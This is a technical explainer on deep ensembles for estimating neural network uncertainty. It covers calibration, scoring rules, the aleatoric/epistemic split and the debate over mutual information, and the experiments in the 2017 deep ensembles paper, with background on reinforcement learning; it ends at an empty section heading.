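# Deep ensembles for predictive uncertainty, from image classifiers to reinforcement learning

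## Background on predictive uncertainty and reinforcement learning

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data from different random seeds. The average of their predictions is the ensemble's answer, and the spread of their predictions is an estimate of how uncertain that answer is. Researchers use deep ensembles in supervised learning, where a network learns to map inputs to known outputs (such as photographs to object names), and in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting and collecting rewards. Much of what they know about the method's reliability comes from supervised learning, and some of the assumptions behind that knowledge fail when a program acts on its own predictions.

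### Why one network's confidence can mislead

A classifier computes one raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The largest $p_k$ is the network's confidence. The formula does not guarantee that the network is right nine times out of ten when its confidence is 0.9.

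Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared two image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes. The average confidence of LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, closely matched its accuracy. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Guo and colleagues offer an explanation based on the training loss, though they don't claim it is causal. Once a large network classifies nearly every training example correctly, it can still lower the loss by pushing its probabilities closer to 1. In one of their training runs, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of the predicted probabilities for those images got worse.

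Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), however, found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that newer image models such as ConvNeXt tend to be underconfident on familiar data. For recent open vision-language models on medical images, *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) reports overconfidence in all three model families it covers, and larger models were no less overconfident. Whether a model is overconfident or underconfident seems to depend on the architecture, the training recipe and the data, so a user can't correct for the error without checking.

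In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) studied networks built from rectified linear units, which pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero. Such a network divides its input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function inside each. As an input is scaled up without limit, it eventually stays in one region, where every logit changes linearly. The gap between the logit with the largest slope and the others then keeps growing, so its softmax probability tends to 1. Under a mild condition this happens in almost every direction, and rescaling the logits afterwards does not prevent it.

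The theorem does not apply directly to images because pixel values have an upper limit, but experiments also found high confidence on unfamiliar images. Hein and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 (ten classes of animals and vehicles) and then tested it on photographs of house numbers. Its confidence in its top class averaged 0.80, compared with 0.95 on CIFAR-10 test images.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

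Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, use a coin flip to illustrate aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the outcome and which more data of the same kind does not remove. They illustrate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the right model and which more data can reduce, by asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili would put the chances at one half in both cases, but a dictionary would answer only the Swahili question.

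One probability of 0.5 cannot show which case applies. Several models together might. Let $p_1,\dots,p_M$ be the probability distributions that $M$ models give for one input, and let $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$ be the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The usual decomposition is

$$\underbrace{H\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p_m\Big)}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

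where $I$ is whatever remains after the subtraction. Suppose two models both give 0.5 for heads. The total is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, each model's own entropy is also 0.693, and $I$ is zero. Now suppose one model is certain of "head" and the other of "tail". Their average is again 0.5 and the total again 0.693, but each model's own entropy is zero, so the whole amount counts as epistemic.

The labels are stronger than the calculation justifies. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) points out that with finite data $I$ only estimates how far predictive uncertainty would fall if the model saw unlimited new data, and that the estimate can be badly wrong.

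Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic also depends on how the problem is set up. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of two classes that overlap when the model sees only one feature. Adding a second feature separates the classes and removes the aleatoric uncertainty, but the richer model needs more data to fit, so epistemic uncertainty rises. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses the example of a coin toss, which is aleatoric only for an observer who can't measure the coin's physical state. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) accordingly treat the split as a modelling convention that depends on the chosen model class and features.

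Whether more data reduces epistemic uncertainty depends on where the data are collected. Young (2026) gives an example in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. All training inputs are at $x=0$, where the labels are fair coin flips. At $x=1$, the label equals a hidden bit that has no effect at $x=0$. Uncertainty about this label is epistemic, since one sample at $x=1$ reveals it, but a million more samples at $x=0$ provide no information about it. A reinforcement learning agent, unlike a program confined to a fixed dataset, can sometimes collect the sample it needs.

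### Scoring probabilities

Calibration is how closely a model's stated probabilities match observed frequencies. In Guo and colleagues' example, a calibrated classifier that makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 should get 80 of them right. The experiments on ensembles repeatedly use three scores, and lower is better for each.

Negative log-likelihood is the average of $-\log p(y)$, where $p(y)$ is the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. It is the usual training loss for classifiers.

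The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, coded as 1 for the class that occurred and 0 for the others. Only some papers divide this distance by the number of classes, so raw values are hard to compare across papers. The figures below include the division.

Expected calibration error sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_1,\dots,B_S$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin:

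$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{|B_s|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_s) - \text{conf}(B_s)\big|$$

To see how they differ, suppose it rains on 80 of 100 days, and three forecasters each give a chance of rain every day. Ana always gives 0.8, and Ben always gives 0.99. Cleo can tell wetter days from drier ones. She gives 0.9 on 50 days, of which 45 are rainy, and 0.7 on the other 50, of which 35 are rainy. All three predict rain every day, so all three have an accuracy of 80%.

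| Forecaster | Negative log-likelihood | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (calibrated) | 0.500 | 0.160 | 0 |
| Ben (overconfident) | 0.929 | 0.196 | 0.19 |
| Cleo (calibrated, more informative) | 0.468 | 0.150 | 0 |

Every score exposes Ben. Expected calibration error can't separate Ana from Cleo, even though Cleo's forecasts are more useful to anyone planning a picnic.

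The first two scores are proper scoring rules. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the distribution she believes, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier score is easy to check. If rain has true probability $q$ and the forecast is $p$, the expected score is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$. Its derivative with respect to $p$ is $2(p-q)$, which is zero only at $p=q$, so exaggerating or hedging makes the expected score worse.

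Expected calibration error fails this test. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) note in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a model that returns the overall class frequencies for every input is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about any particular input. Ana uses the same strategy. Proper scores also have weaknesses. Negative log-likelihood heavily penalizes rare confident mistakes. A wrong prediction at 0.9999 incurs a loss of 9.2, compared with 4.6 at 0.99, while the Brier score barely distinguishes the two. Results on ensembles are easiest to trust when a proper score and the calibration error agree.

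Temperature scaling corrects miscalibrated confidence on familiar data with little computation. It divides all logits by one constant, fitted on held-out examples, which changes the confidence but not the predicted class. Hekler and colleagues cut ConvNeXt's calibration error from 0.094 to 0.016 this way, though the benefit shrinks, and can reverse, as the inputs move away from the training data. The case for an ensemble's extra computation therefore rests mostly on its performance on unfamiliar inputs.

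### Two kinds of unfamiliar input

An out-of-distribution input comes from a different distribution than the training data. The term covers two situations that need different tests, and Ovadia and colleagues treat them separately.

A shifted input, such as a blurred photograph of a dog or a rotated 7, still belongs to one of the classes the network learned. It therefore has a correct label, so an experimenter can compute accuracy and all the scores above. Ideally, the network's confidence falls in step with its accuracy as the distortion gets worse.

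When an input belongs to none of the classes a classifier knows, none of the available labels is correct. For example, Hein and colleagues gave images of house numbers to a classifier of animals and vehicles. Accuracy and calibration are meaningless for such inputs, so the experimenter can only check whether the predicted probabilities spread out over the classes and whether a confidence threshold would separate these inputs from ordinary ones. A method can do well on only one of these two tests.

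### Bayesian neural networks and Monte Carlo dropout

Two older approaches supply the usual comparisons for ensembles. A Bayesian neural network replaces the single setting of the weights $w$ with a probability distribution over settings. The user chooses a prior distribution, the data $D$ turn it into a posterior $p(w \mid D)$, and the prediction averages over all weight settings in proportion to their posterior probability:

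$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network of practical size. Variational inference approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution, commonly an independent Gaussian for each weight, which doubles the number of parameters to learn. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws samples that approach the true posterior, and Gillis and Trappenberg describe it as more faithful but much more computationally intensive.

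Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani introduced in 2016, estimates epistemic uncertainty using one ordinary network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step to limit overfitting. Practitioners normally disable it at prediction time, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on. The user runs the same input through the network many times, with different units missing each time, and uses the variance of the outputs as the measure of uncertainty. Training takes no more compute than for a single network, but all the predictions come from variations on one set of weights.

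### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by interacting with an environment. At each step, the agent observes a state $s$ (such as the current screen of a video game), takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r$ and moves to the next state $s'$. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The aim is to find a policy that maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards, where a reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. With a discount factor $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps ahead counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

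The Q-function $Q(s,a)$ is the expected sum of discounted rewards after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. An agent with an accurate Q-function for the best policy would only have to choose the action with the highest value. No dataset contains these values, however, so the agent has to build them up from its own estimates. In Q-learning, the method behind the deep Q-network, it fits $Q(s,a)$ to a temporal-difference target

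$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

by reducing the squared error $(y - Q(s,a))^2$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 and an estimate of 10 for the best next action, the target is 10. If the next action is really worth only 5, the target should have been 5.5, and the agent trains towards a number that is 4.5 too high. The literature calls this practice bootstrapping, a word statisticians use for something unrelated, the random resampling of a dataset.

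The maximum in the target biases such errors upwards. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently off by $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The larger estimate is $+1$ in three cases out of four and $-1$ in the other, so it averages 0.5. Lockwood and Si (2022), in *A Review of Uncertainty for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list this overestimation as one of the harms of epistemic uncertainty. They add that longer training does not always solve the problem, because an agent can forget early parts of its environment while it practises later ones.

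Exploration means trying actions that do not currently look best, in case they turn out better. An agent explores more efficiently if it can tell epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. High epistemic uncertainty about part of the environment suggests that the agent has rarely been there and could learn something by going. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much the agent learns, so an agent that sought it out would keep returning to a slot machine whose odds it already knew. Counting visits to each state would separate the two cases directly, but the counts are useless when there are too many states to visit any of them twice.

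In online reinforcement learning, the agent collects data by interacting with its environment. If it overestimates an action's value, it tends to try the action, get a poor reward and revise the estimate. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns a policy from a fixed dataset of recorded states, actions and rewards, so it can't try an action that is missing from the data. An overestimate of that action's value can persist and spread to other estimates through the training targets.

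Supervised learning normally assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from one distribution, and that each training label comes from outside the model. Reinforcement learning breaks both assumptions. The states an agent visits change as its policy changes, and its training targets include its own estimates. The members of an ensemble of Q-functions may therefore agree on a value because the data support it, or because they have all trained towards the same mistaken target.

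## The 2017 method of training and combining several networks

Most deep ensembles follow a method that Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell of DeepMind described in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) and presented at the NIPS conference in 2017. Researchers had long averaged several networks to improve accuracy, and Bootstrapped DQN already used several value estimates to guide exploration in reinforcement learning. Lakshminarayanan and his colleagues wanted to know whether averaging would also give good uncertainty estimates in supervised learning. Their method needs only small changes to ordinary training, whereas a Bayesian neural network needs a different training procedure.

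### A mean and a variance from each network

In a regression problem, a network predicts a number, such as a house price. It usually outputs a single value and is trained to minimise the squared error, but that value gives no indication of how far off it might be. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues instead gave each network two outputs, a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$, an idea they took from a 1994 paper by Nix and Weigend. Together these describe a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, over the possible values of $y$. Because the variance depends on the input, the network can learn that outcomes are noisier for some inputs than for others.

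A variance must be positive, but the raw output of a network can be negative. The second output therefore passes through the softplus function, $\log(1+e^z)$, which is positive for every $z$. Adding a small constant, such as $10^{-6}$, keeps the variance far enough from zero to avoid numerical problems.

The training loss is the negative log-likelihood of the observed value under that Gaussian:

$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\log \sigma^2(x)}{2} + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)} + \text{constant}$$

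The two terms pull the variance in opposite directions. Suppose the predicted mean misses the observed value by 2. Leaving out the constant, the loss is 2.00 with a predicted variance of 1, 1.19 with a variance of 4, and 2.32 with a variance of 100. The loss is lowest at 4, the squared error. Over many examples with similar inputs, the best variance is their average squared error, so the second output learns the size of the noise without noise labels.

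Gillis and Trappenberg describe a known weakness of this loss in their survey. The gradient that corrects the mean is $(\mu - y)/\sigma^2$. If a network fits some region badly early in training, it can lower its loss by raising the variance there, which then shrinks the gradient that would have improved the fit. Later variants of the loss reweight the examples to counteract this. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found the plain loss satisfactory in their experiments, though they warned that it might overfit and that a single Gaussian might be too restrictive for some data.

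Classifiers need no second output because their softmax probabilities already form a distribution over the classes. Their usual training loss is also a proper scoring rule.

### Five random starts on the same data

The full procedure has four steps.

1. Choose the number of members $M$. The recommended default is 5.
2. Draw random starting weights for each network separately.
3. Train each network on the whole dataset, in its own random order, with the loss above. The networks never interact, so they can train on five machines at once.
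4. At prediction time, run the input through every network and average the $M$ predictive distributions with equal weight.

The original algorithm also has an optional step, adversarial training. For each training example, it computes the direction in which a tiny change to the input would raise the loss, and makes a second example by moving the input a little way in that direction:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

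The network then trains on both $x$ and $x'$ with the same target $y$. The step size $\epsilon$ is 1% of the input's range, or 2.55 for pixel values between 0 and 255. This is meant to smooth the predictions around each training example. Moving $x$ in random directions would do this less efficiently, because most of them hardly change the loss.

The extra step helped at every ensemble size on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. On photographs of house numbers, it helped a single network slightly, and the benefit shrank as more networks were added. It made no significant difference on the regression datasets. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues conclude that the step is not strictly necessary, and Gillis and Trappenberg leave it out of their description of the method.

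A more consequential choice was to give every member the same data. Many earlier ensembles, including random forests, used the resampling bootstrap, in which each member trains on its own random resample of the dataset. A resample consists of $N$ draws from the $N$ examples, with replacement. The probability that a given example appears at least once is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^N \;\longrightarrow\; 1 - e^{-1} \approx 0.632$$

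as $N$ grows. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, each member would see about 31,600 different images, many of them more than once, and would never see the other 18,400.

Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on the kind of model. Breiman, who introduced random forests, showed that a forest's error depends on how accurate the individual trees are and how closely their errors match. Resampling makes the errors match less but also makes each model worse. It is a good way to get variety from a model that always reaches the same solution from the same data. Neural networks already reach different solutions from different random starts, so resampling makes them less accurate to add variety they mostly have. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues report that resampling made their results worse, but give no figures for the comparison. They cite Lee and colleagues, who had found the same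 for accuracy.

### Mean and variance of the mixture

For one input $x$, member $m$ gives a Gaussian with mean $\mu_m$ and variance $\sigma_m^2$. The ensemble's predictive distribution is their equal-weight mixture. Drawing an outcome from it amounts to picking a member at random and then drawing from that member's Gaussian. The mixture's mean is therefore the average of the members' means:

$$\mu_* = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mu_m$$

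To find the variance, start with the average of $y^2$. For any distribution, this equals the variance plus the squared mean. Member $m$ contributes $\sigma_m^2 + \mu_m^2$, and the mixture averages these contributions. Subtracting the squared mean of the mixture gives its variance:

$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(\sigma_m^2 + \mu_m^2\big) - \mu_*^2$$

The 2017 paper prints the formula in this form, which is convenient to compute but hard to interpret. Expanding the squared distances between the members' means and $\mu_*$ makes it clearer:

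$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m - \mu_*)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mu_m^2 - 2\mu_*^2 + \mu_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mu_m^2 - \mu_*^2$$

The right-hand side is exactly what remains of $\sigma_*^2$ after removing the average of the $\sigma_m^2$. Therefore

$$\sigma_*^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2}_{\text{average of the variances}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m - \mu_*)^2}_{\text{variance of the means}}$$

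This is the law of total variance. The first term is the usual estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, and the second, the members' disagreement, is the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The derivation doesn't require the members' distributions to be Gaussian, only to have a finite mean and variance.

The following table applies the formula to three members and two inputs, one like the training data and one unlike it.

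| | Familiar input | Unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 (mean, variance) | (2.0, 0.25) | (0.5, 0.25) |
| Member 2 | (2.2, 0.16) | (3.0, 0.16) |
| Member 3 | (1.8, 0.25) | (5.5, 0.25) |
| Mixture mean | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Average of the variances | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Variance of the means | 0.027 | 4.17 |
| Total variance | 0.247 | 4.39 |
| Standard deviation | 0.50 | 2.09 |

Each member gives the same variance on both inputs, so the increase on the second comes entirely from disagreement among the members. The variance from a single network would not show it.

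The 0.22 is less reliable on the unfamiliar input than on the familiar one, because training fitted the variance output only where there were data. Elsewhere, both the variance and the mean are extrapolated. The disagreement is also a rough figure. Dividing by $M$ gives the exact variance of this particular mixture, but estimating the spread of networks from all possible seeds usually means dividing by $M-1$, which raises 4.17 to 6.25 with three members.

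Lakshminarayanan and colleagues simplify further by replacing the mixture with a single Gaussian that has the same mean and variance, so that quantiles and interval probabilities are easy to compute. This changes little for the familiar input. For the unfamiliar input, the mixture has three separate peaks, at 0.5, 3.0 and 5.5, while the Gaussian has one broad peak at 3.0. At $y = 1.75$, halfway between the first two peaks, the Gaussian's density is 0.16, about eleven times the mixture's 0.014. The Gaussian also gives values above 7 a probability of 2.8%, compared with less than 0.05% under the mixture.

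Keeping the mean and variance is enough for a user who needs only the size of the uncertainty, but a user who has to act on the prediction may lose something important. The three peaks correspond to rival hypotheses about the answer, and a value between them may be one to which every member assigns low probability. These peaks reflect disagreement among the members rather than several kinds of real outcome. If the data clustered around two values for the same input, each Gaussian member would cover both clusters with one wide curve. Representing those clusters would require a different output layer, such as the mixture density networks that the 2017 paper mentions as an extension.

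### Averaging probabilities and splitting the entropy

For a classifier, the ensemble's prediction is the average of the members' softmax probabilities. Gillis and Trappenberg note that averaging the logits first gives a different confidence. For example, if two members assign probabilities of 0.99 and 0.5 to a class, the average probability is 0.745. Averaging their logits and then applying the softmax gives 0.909, because the confident member's large logit dominates.

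Entropy takes the place of variance. In the split given earlier, the aleatoric part was the members' average entropy, and the remainder $I$, the epistemic part, is usually called mutual information. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* explains why one problem calls for variance and the other for entropy. If a forecaster has to give a single number and is scored by squared error, the smallest loss she can expect under her own beliefs is the variance of those beliefs. If she instead has to give a distribution and is scored by negative log-likelihood, the smallest expected loss is their entropy.

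Consider two members that both give 50/50 for a pair of classes, and two members that give 99/1 and 1/99.

| Members | Averaged prediction | Total entropy | Mean member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 and 50/50 | 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 99/1 and 1/99 | 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |

As with the coin and the Swahili word, only the members' separate predictions distinguish the two rows. A single network can even be more confident on the input that the members disagree about. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) proves that if two inputs have the same total entropy, some members must be more confident on the input with the higher mutual information. A user who had trained only one of the networks in the table would see 50% confidence on the coin flip and 99% on the disputed input.

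Mutual information also equals the members' average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ensemble's prediction, where $D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log (p_k / q_k)$ measures how far a distribution $p$ departs from $q$:

$$I = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} D_{KL}\big(p_m \,\|\, \bar p\big), \qquad \bar p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m$$

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used the sum of these divergences, which equals $M$ times $I$, to find the images on which their networks disagreed most. $I$ can never exceed $\log M$. For five members it is at most 1.61, however many classes there are, while the total entropy over the 1,000 classes of ImageNet can reach 6.91. On a problem with many classes, disagreement within a small ensemble therefore cannot account for all of a large total entropy.

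### The dispute over mutual information

The formulas above are standard. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026), published this month, still uses the entropy split with plain averages over a finite set of predictions. Since 2022, several papers have questioned whether $I$ measures epistemic uncertainty. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the mathematics but object to this interpretation.

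Wimmer and colleagues' main example is a coin of unknown bias. One learner considers every probability of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely, which is the usual way to represent complete ignorance. With logarithms to base 2, so that a fair coin has an entropy of 1, this learner has an aleatoric uncertainty of 0.72 and an epistemic uncertainty of only 0.28. A second learner knows that the coin has either two heads or two tails. It has ruled out every coin in between, yet its epistemic uncertainty is 1.00, the highest possible. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

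The score makes sense if it is taken to measure only how much a learner would learn from the next observation. The second learner would learn everything from one flip, while the first would learn very little. Wimmer and colleagues grant this, and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* reaches a compatible view. It describes $I$ as an approximate measure of the short-run reduction in uncertainty about the model's parameters. This explains why $I$ has been useful for choosing new training data even though it can be a poor estimate of everything left to learn. Much of the disagreement is about which of these two quantities "epistemic" should mean.

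Mutual information, $I$, can also stay low when the members of a small ensemble disagree. If one member predicts 60/40 and the other 40/60, they favour different classes, but $I$ is only 0.020 out of a total uncertainty of 0.693, or about 3%. Gillis and Trappenberg list this low value for spread-out but distinct predictions among the main criticisms of the measure.

Wimmer and colleagues also expected the epistemic score to depend only on how far apart the hypotheses are. It depends on where they are as well. Two members that give 0.4 and 0.6 for a class differ by 0.2, and so do two members that give 0.79 and 0.99, but the second pair has a mutual information of 0.062, three times as high. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, derive the reason. For two classes and a large training set, the mutual information is approximately

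$$I \approx \frac{\text{variance of the predicted probability}}{2p(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the true probability. The denominator is small when the outcome is nearly certain. Jain and Bates consider this sensible, since doubt about a nearly certain outcome is doubt that more data can remove. So a property that one paper counts as a defect has a reasonable defence in the other, at least for a user who wants to know where more data would help.

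The objection to the aleatoric part is harder to answer. The members' average entropy is computed from their current predictions, so when those predictions are poor, the estimate of the noise is poor too. A learner that has seen no data should have maximal total uncertainty and maximal epistemic uncertainty. If both have the same maximum and the total is the sum of the epistemic and aleatoric parts, the aleatoric part must be zero, even when the outcome is noisy. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that the total minus the epistemic part is at best a lower bound on the true noise.

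Researchers tested the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty on ensembles of ten networks. In one experiment, they trained the networks on between 1% and 100% of the available images. If the split worked, the aleatoric estimate would rise toward its constant true level as the training data increased. In three of four cases it started high and fell, most visibly on CIFAR-10. The epistemic estimate also stayed low with very little training data, even though the networks performed badly.

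Another experiment trained networks to distinguish tall rectangles from wide ones, then tested them on irregular polygons. The deep ensemble's total uncertainty rose, as it should have, but the increase was in both the aleatoric and epistemic parts. With a Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around the weights of one trained network, almost all of the increase was in the epistemic part. Total uncertainty behaved fairly sensibly throughout these tests, so the evidence is mainly against interpreting the two parts separately.

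*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found a related problem on ImageNet. Some correlation between the two kinds of uncertainty is unavoidable there, with a rank correlation of up to 0.45 between the true aleatoric uncertainty and various epistemic estimates. But the aleatoric and epistemic estimates from the entropy split correlate much more strongly. The paper attributes this to both estimates coming from the same logits, which limits how differently they can behave.

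Several replacements compare the members with each other instead of with their average. One is the expected pairwise Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\text{EPKL} = \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} D_{KL}\big(p_i \,\|\, p_j\big)$$

It responds more strongly to disagreement, sometimes too strongly. For the members that give 99/1 and 1/99, it is 2.25. For members that give 99.99/0.01 and 0.01/99.99, it rises to 4.60, while the mutual information rises only from 0.637 to 0.692. A single member that gives some class a probability near zero can dominate the score. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each pair of members with that pair's own average, has an upper limit and so avoids this problem, but it is less sensitive. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) builds the measures from different scoring rules, and *Label-wise Aleatoric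 and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) builds them from each class separately. Gillis and Trappenberg decline to name a best measure for detecting unfamiliar inputs, because the result depends on the ensemble and on the type of shift.

All these measures are computed from a given set of members. Jain and Bates studied which sources of uncertainty those members can reflect. Since every member of a deep ensemble trains on the same data, their disagreement does not include how the predictions would have changed with a different sample. To estimate this missing part, Jain and Bates trained whole ensembles on many randomly reweighted versions of a dataset. Their weights kept every example in the training data, because they worried that ordinary resampling would hurt the networks by leaving examples out. They then split the total mutual information into a part due to the seeds and a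 part due to the data.

| Dataset | Data part relative to seed part | Ordinary deep ensemble relative to seed part |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Skin lesions (900 training images) | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| News articles | 0.42 | 0.88 |

The figures are slopes of fitted lines, so they describe typical inputs. On all four datasets, the seeds contributed more to the combined total than the data did, and an ordinary deep ensemble's estimate was close to the seeds' contribution. By these figures, a deep ensemble misses between about a fifth of the total (CIFAR-10) and nearly half of it (skin lesions). Jain and Bates nevertheless see the seeds' larger contribution as an explanation of why deep ensembles work well. Their proof that the combined total approaches the Bayesian answer assumes that the model family contains the truth and that the data determine the parameters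 uniquely, and they acknowledge that both assumptions are doubtful for deep networks.

### The experiments on regression

The first experiment in the 2017 paper used 20 points from the curve $y = x^3$, with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 3. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared their method with a common shortcut, which trains five networks on the squared error and uses the spread of their predictions as the uncertainty. In their plots, training a network to predict the variance as well as the mean improved the uncertainty estimates. Combining five such networks improved them further, especially away from the training points.

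They then tested small networks with one hidden layer on ten standard regression datasets, comparing an ensemble of five with published results for Monte Carlo dropout and for probabilistic backpropagation, an approximate Bayesian method. The ensemble had the lowest average negative log-likelihood on eight datasets, and Monte Carlo dropout was ahead by 0.02 or less on the other two. The ensemble did less well on root mean squared error, which measures only the accuracy of the predicted mean.

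| Dataset | Error, dropout | Error, ensemble | Neg. log-likelihood, dropout | Neg. log-likelihood, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 2.97 | 3.28 | 2.46 | 2.41 |
| Concrete | 5.23 | 6.03 | 3.04 | 3.06 |
| Energy | 1.66 | 2.09 | 1.99 | 1.38 |
| Protein | 4.36 | 4.71 | 2.89 | 2.83 |
| Yacht | 1.11 | 1.58 | 1.55 | 1.18 |

The ensemble's average error was higher than dropout's on eight of the ten datasets, although many of the differences are within the reported margins. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues attribute this to the training loss, which rewards a good distribution rather than an accurate mean. Their supplementary results mostly support this explanation. Five networks trained on the squared error had a lower error than the original ensemble on Energy (1.61) and Concrete (5.73), but a much higher error on Yacht (2.78).

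The supplementary results also show that, on Boston housing, most of the gain over the shortcut came from learning the variance, and a smaller part came from having several networks. The shortcut had a negative log-likelihood of 17.28 with five squared-error networks and 10.61 with ten. One network with a variance output scored 2.55, and five of them scored 2.41.

A calibration test on a dataset of song release years shows why. For each song, the experimenters computed an interval that should contain the true year 80% of the time. The intervals from five squared-error networks contained it only 20% of the time, while those from networks with a variance output contained it close to 80% of the time. The spread of the members' means leaves out the noise in the outcome. On the familiar input in the earlier example, using only the variance of the means would shrink the standard deviation from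 0.50 to 0.16, and an interval meant to cover 80% of outcomes would cover about a third. Disagreement between members can still help rank inputs from familiar to unfamiliar, but it is not a calibrated error bar by itself.

### The experiments on classification

On handwritten digits and house numbers, the ensembles beat Monte Carlo dropout in accuracy, negative log-likelihood and Brier score when both methods averaged the same number of predictions. Because computing power was limited, the ImageNet experiment tested only how the results change with $M$.

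| Members | Top-1 error | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 |

Adding the second network gave more than half of the total improvement in likelihood. Going from one network to five cut the error by 3.1 percentage points, and five more cut it by another 0.4, which supports the default of $M = 5$ when computation is limited. The comparison does not include one larger network with the same total computation, so it can't show that an ensemble is the best use of that computation.

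The last experiments tested networks on classes they had never seen. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on MNIST digits and then gave them images of letters in the same format, for which the predicted probabilities should spread over all ten digits. Both deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout had low entropy on digits, as they should. On letters, the ensemble's entropy rose much faster with $M$ than dropout's, and dropout still assigned almost all the probability to a single digit for some letters. A similar test with house numbers for training and CIFAR-10 objects for testing had the same outcome. So did a test of networks trained only on ImageNet dog breeds and given images of other things, though it compared only ensembles of different sizes.

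They also mixed digits and letters in one test set and measured accuracy only on images where the confidence exceeded a threshold. If the confidence is useful, raising the threshold should raise the accuracy. With dropout, accuracy could remain low even at high thresholds, because the network misclassified letters with high confidence. The ensembles were much more robust.

The members disagreed most on letters that look nothing like a digit, and least on the letter I and some versions of J, which look like a handwritten 1. Every member had learned from the same examples to classify a vertical stroke as a 1, despite starting from different random weights.

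## Why networks from different seeds disagree, and where they do not

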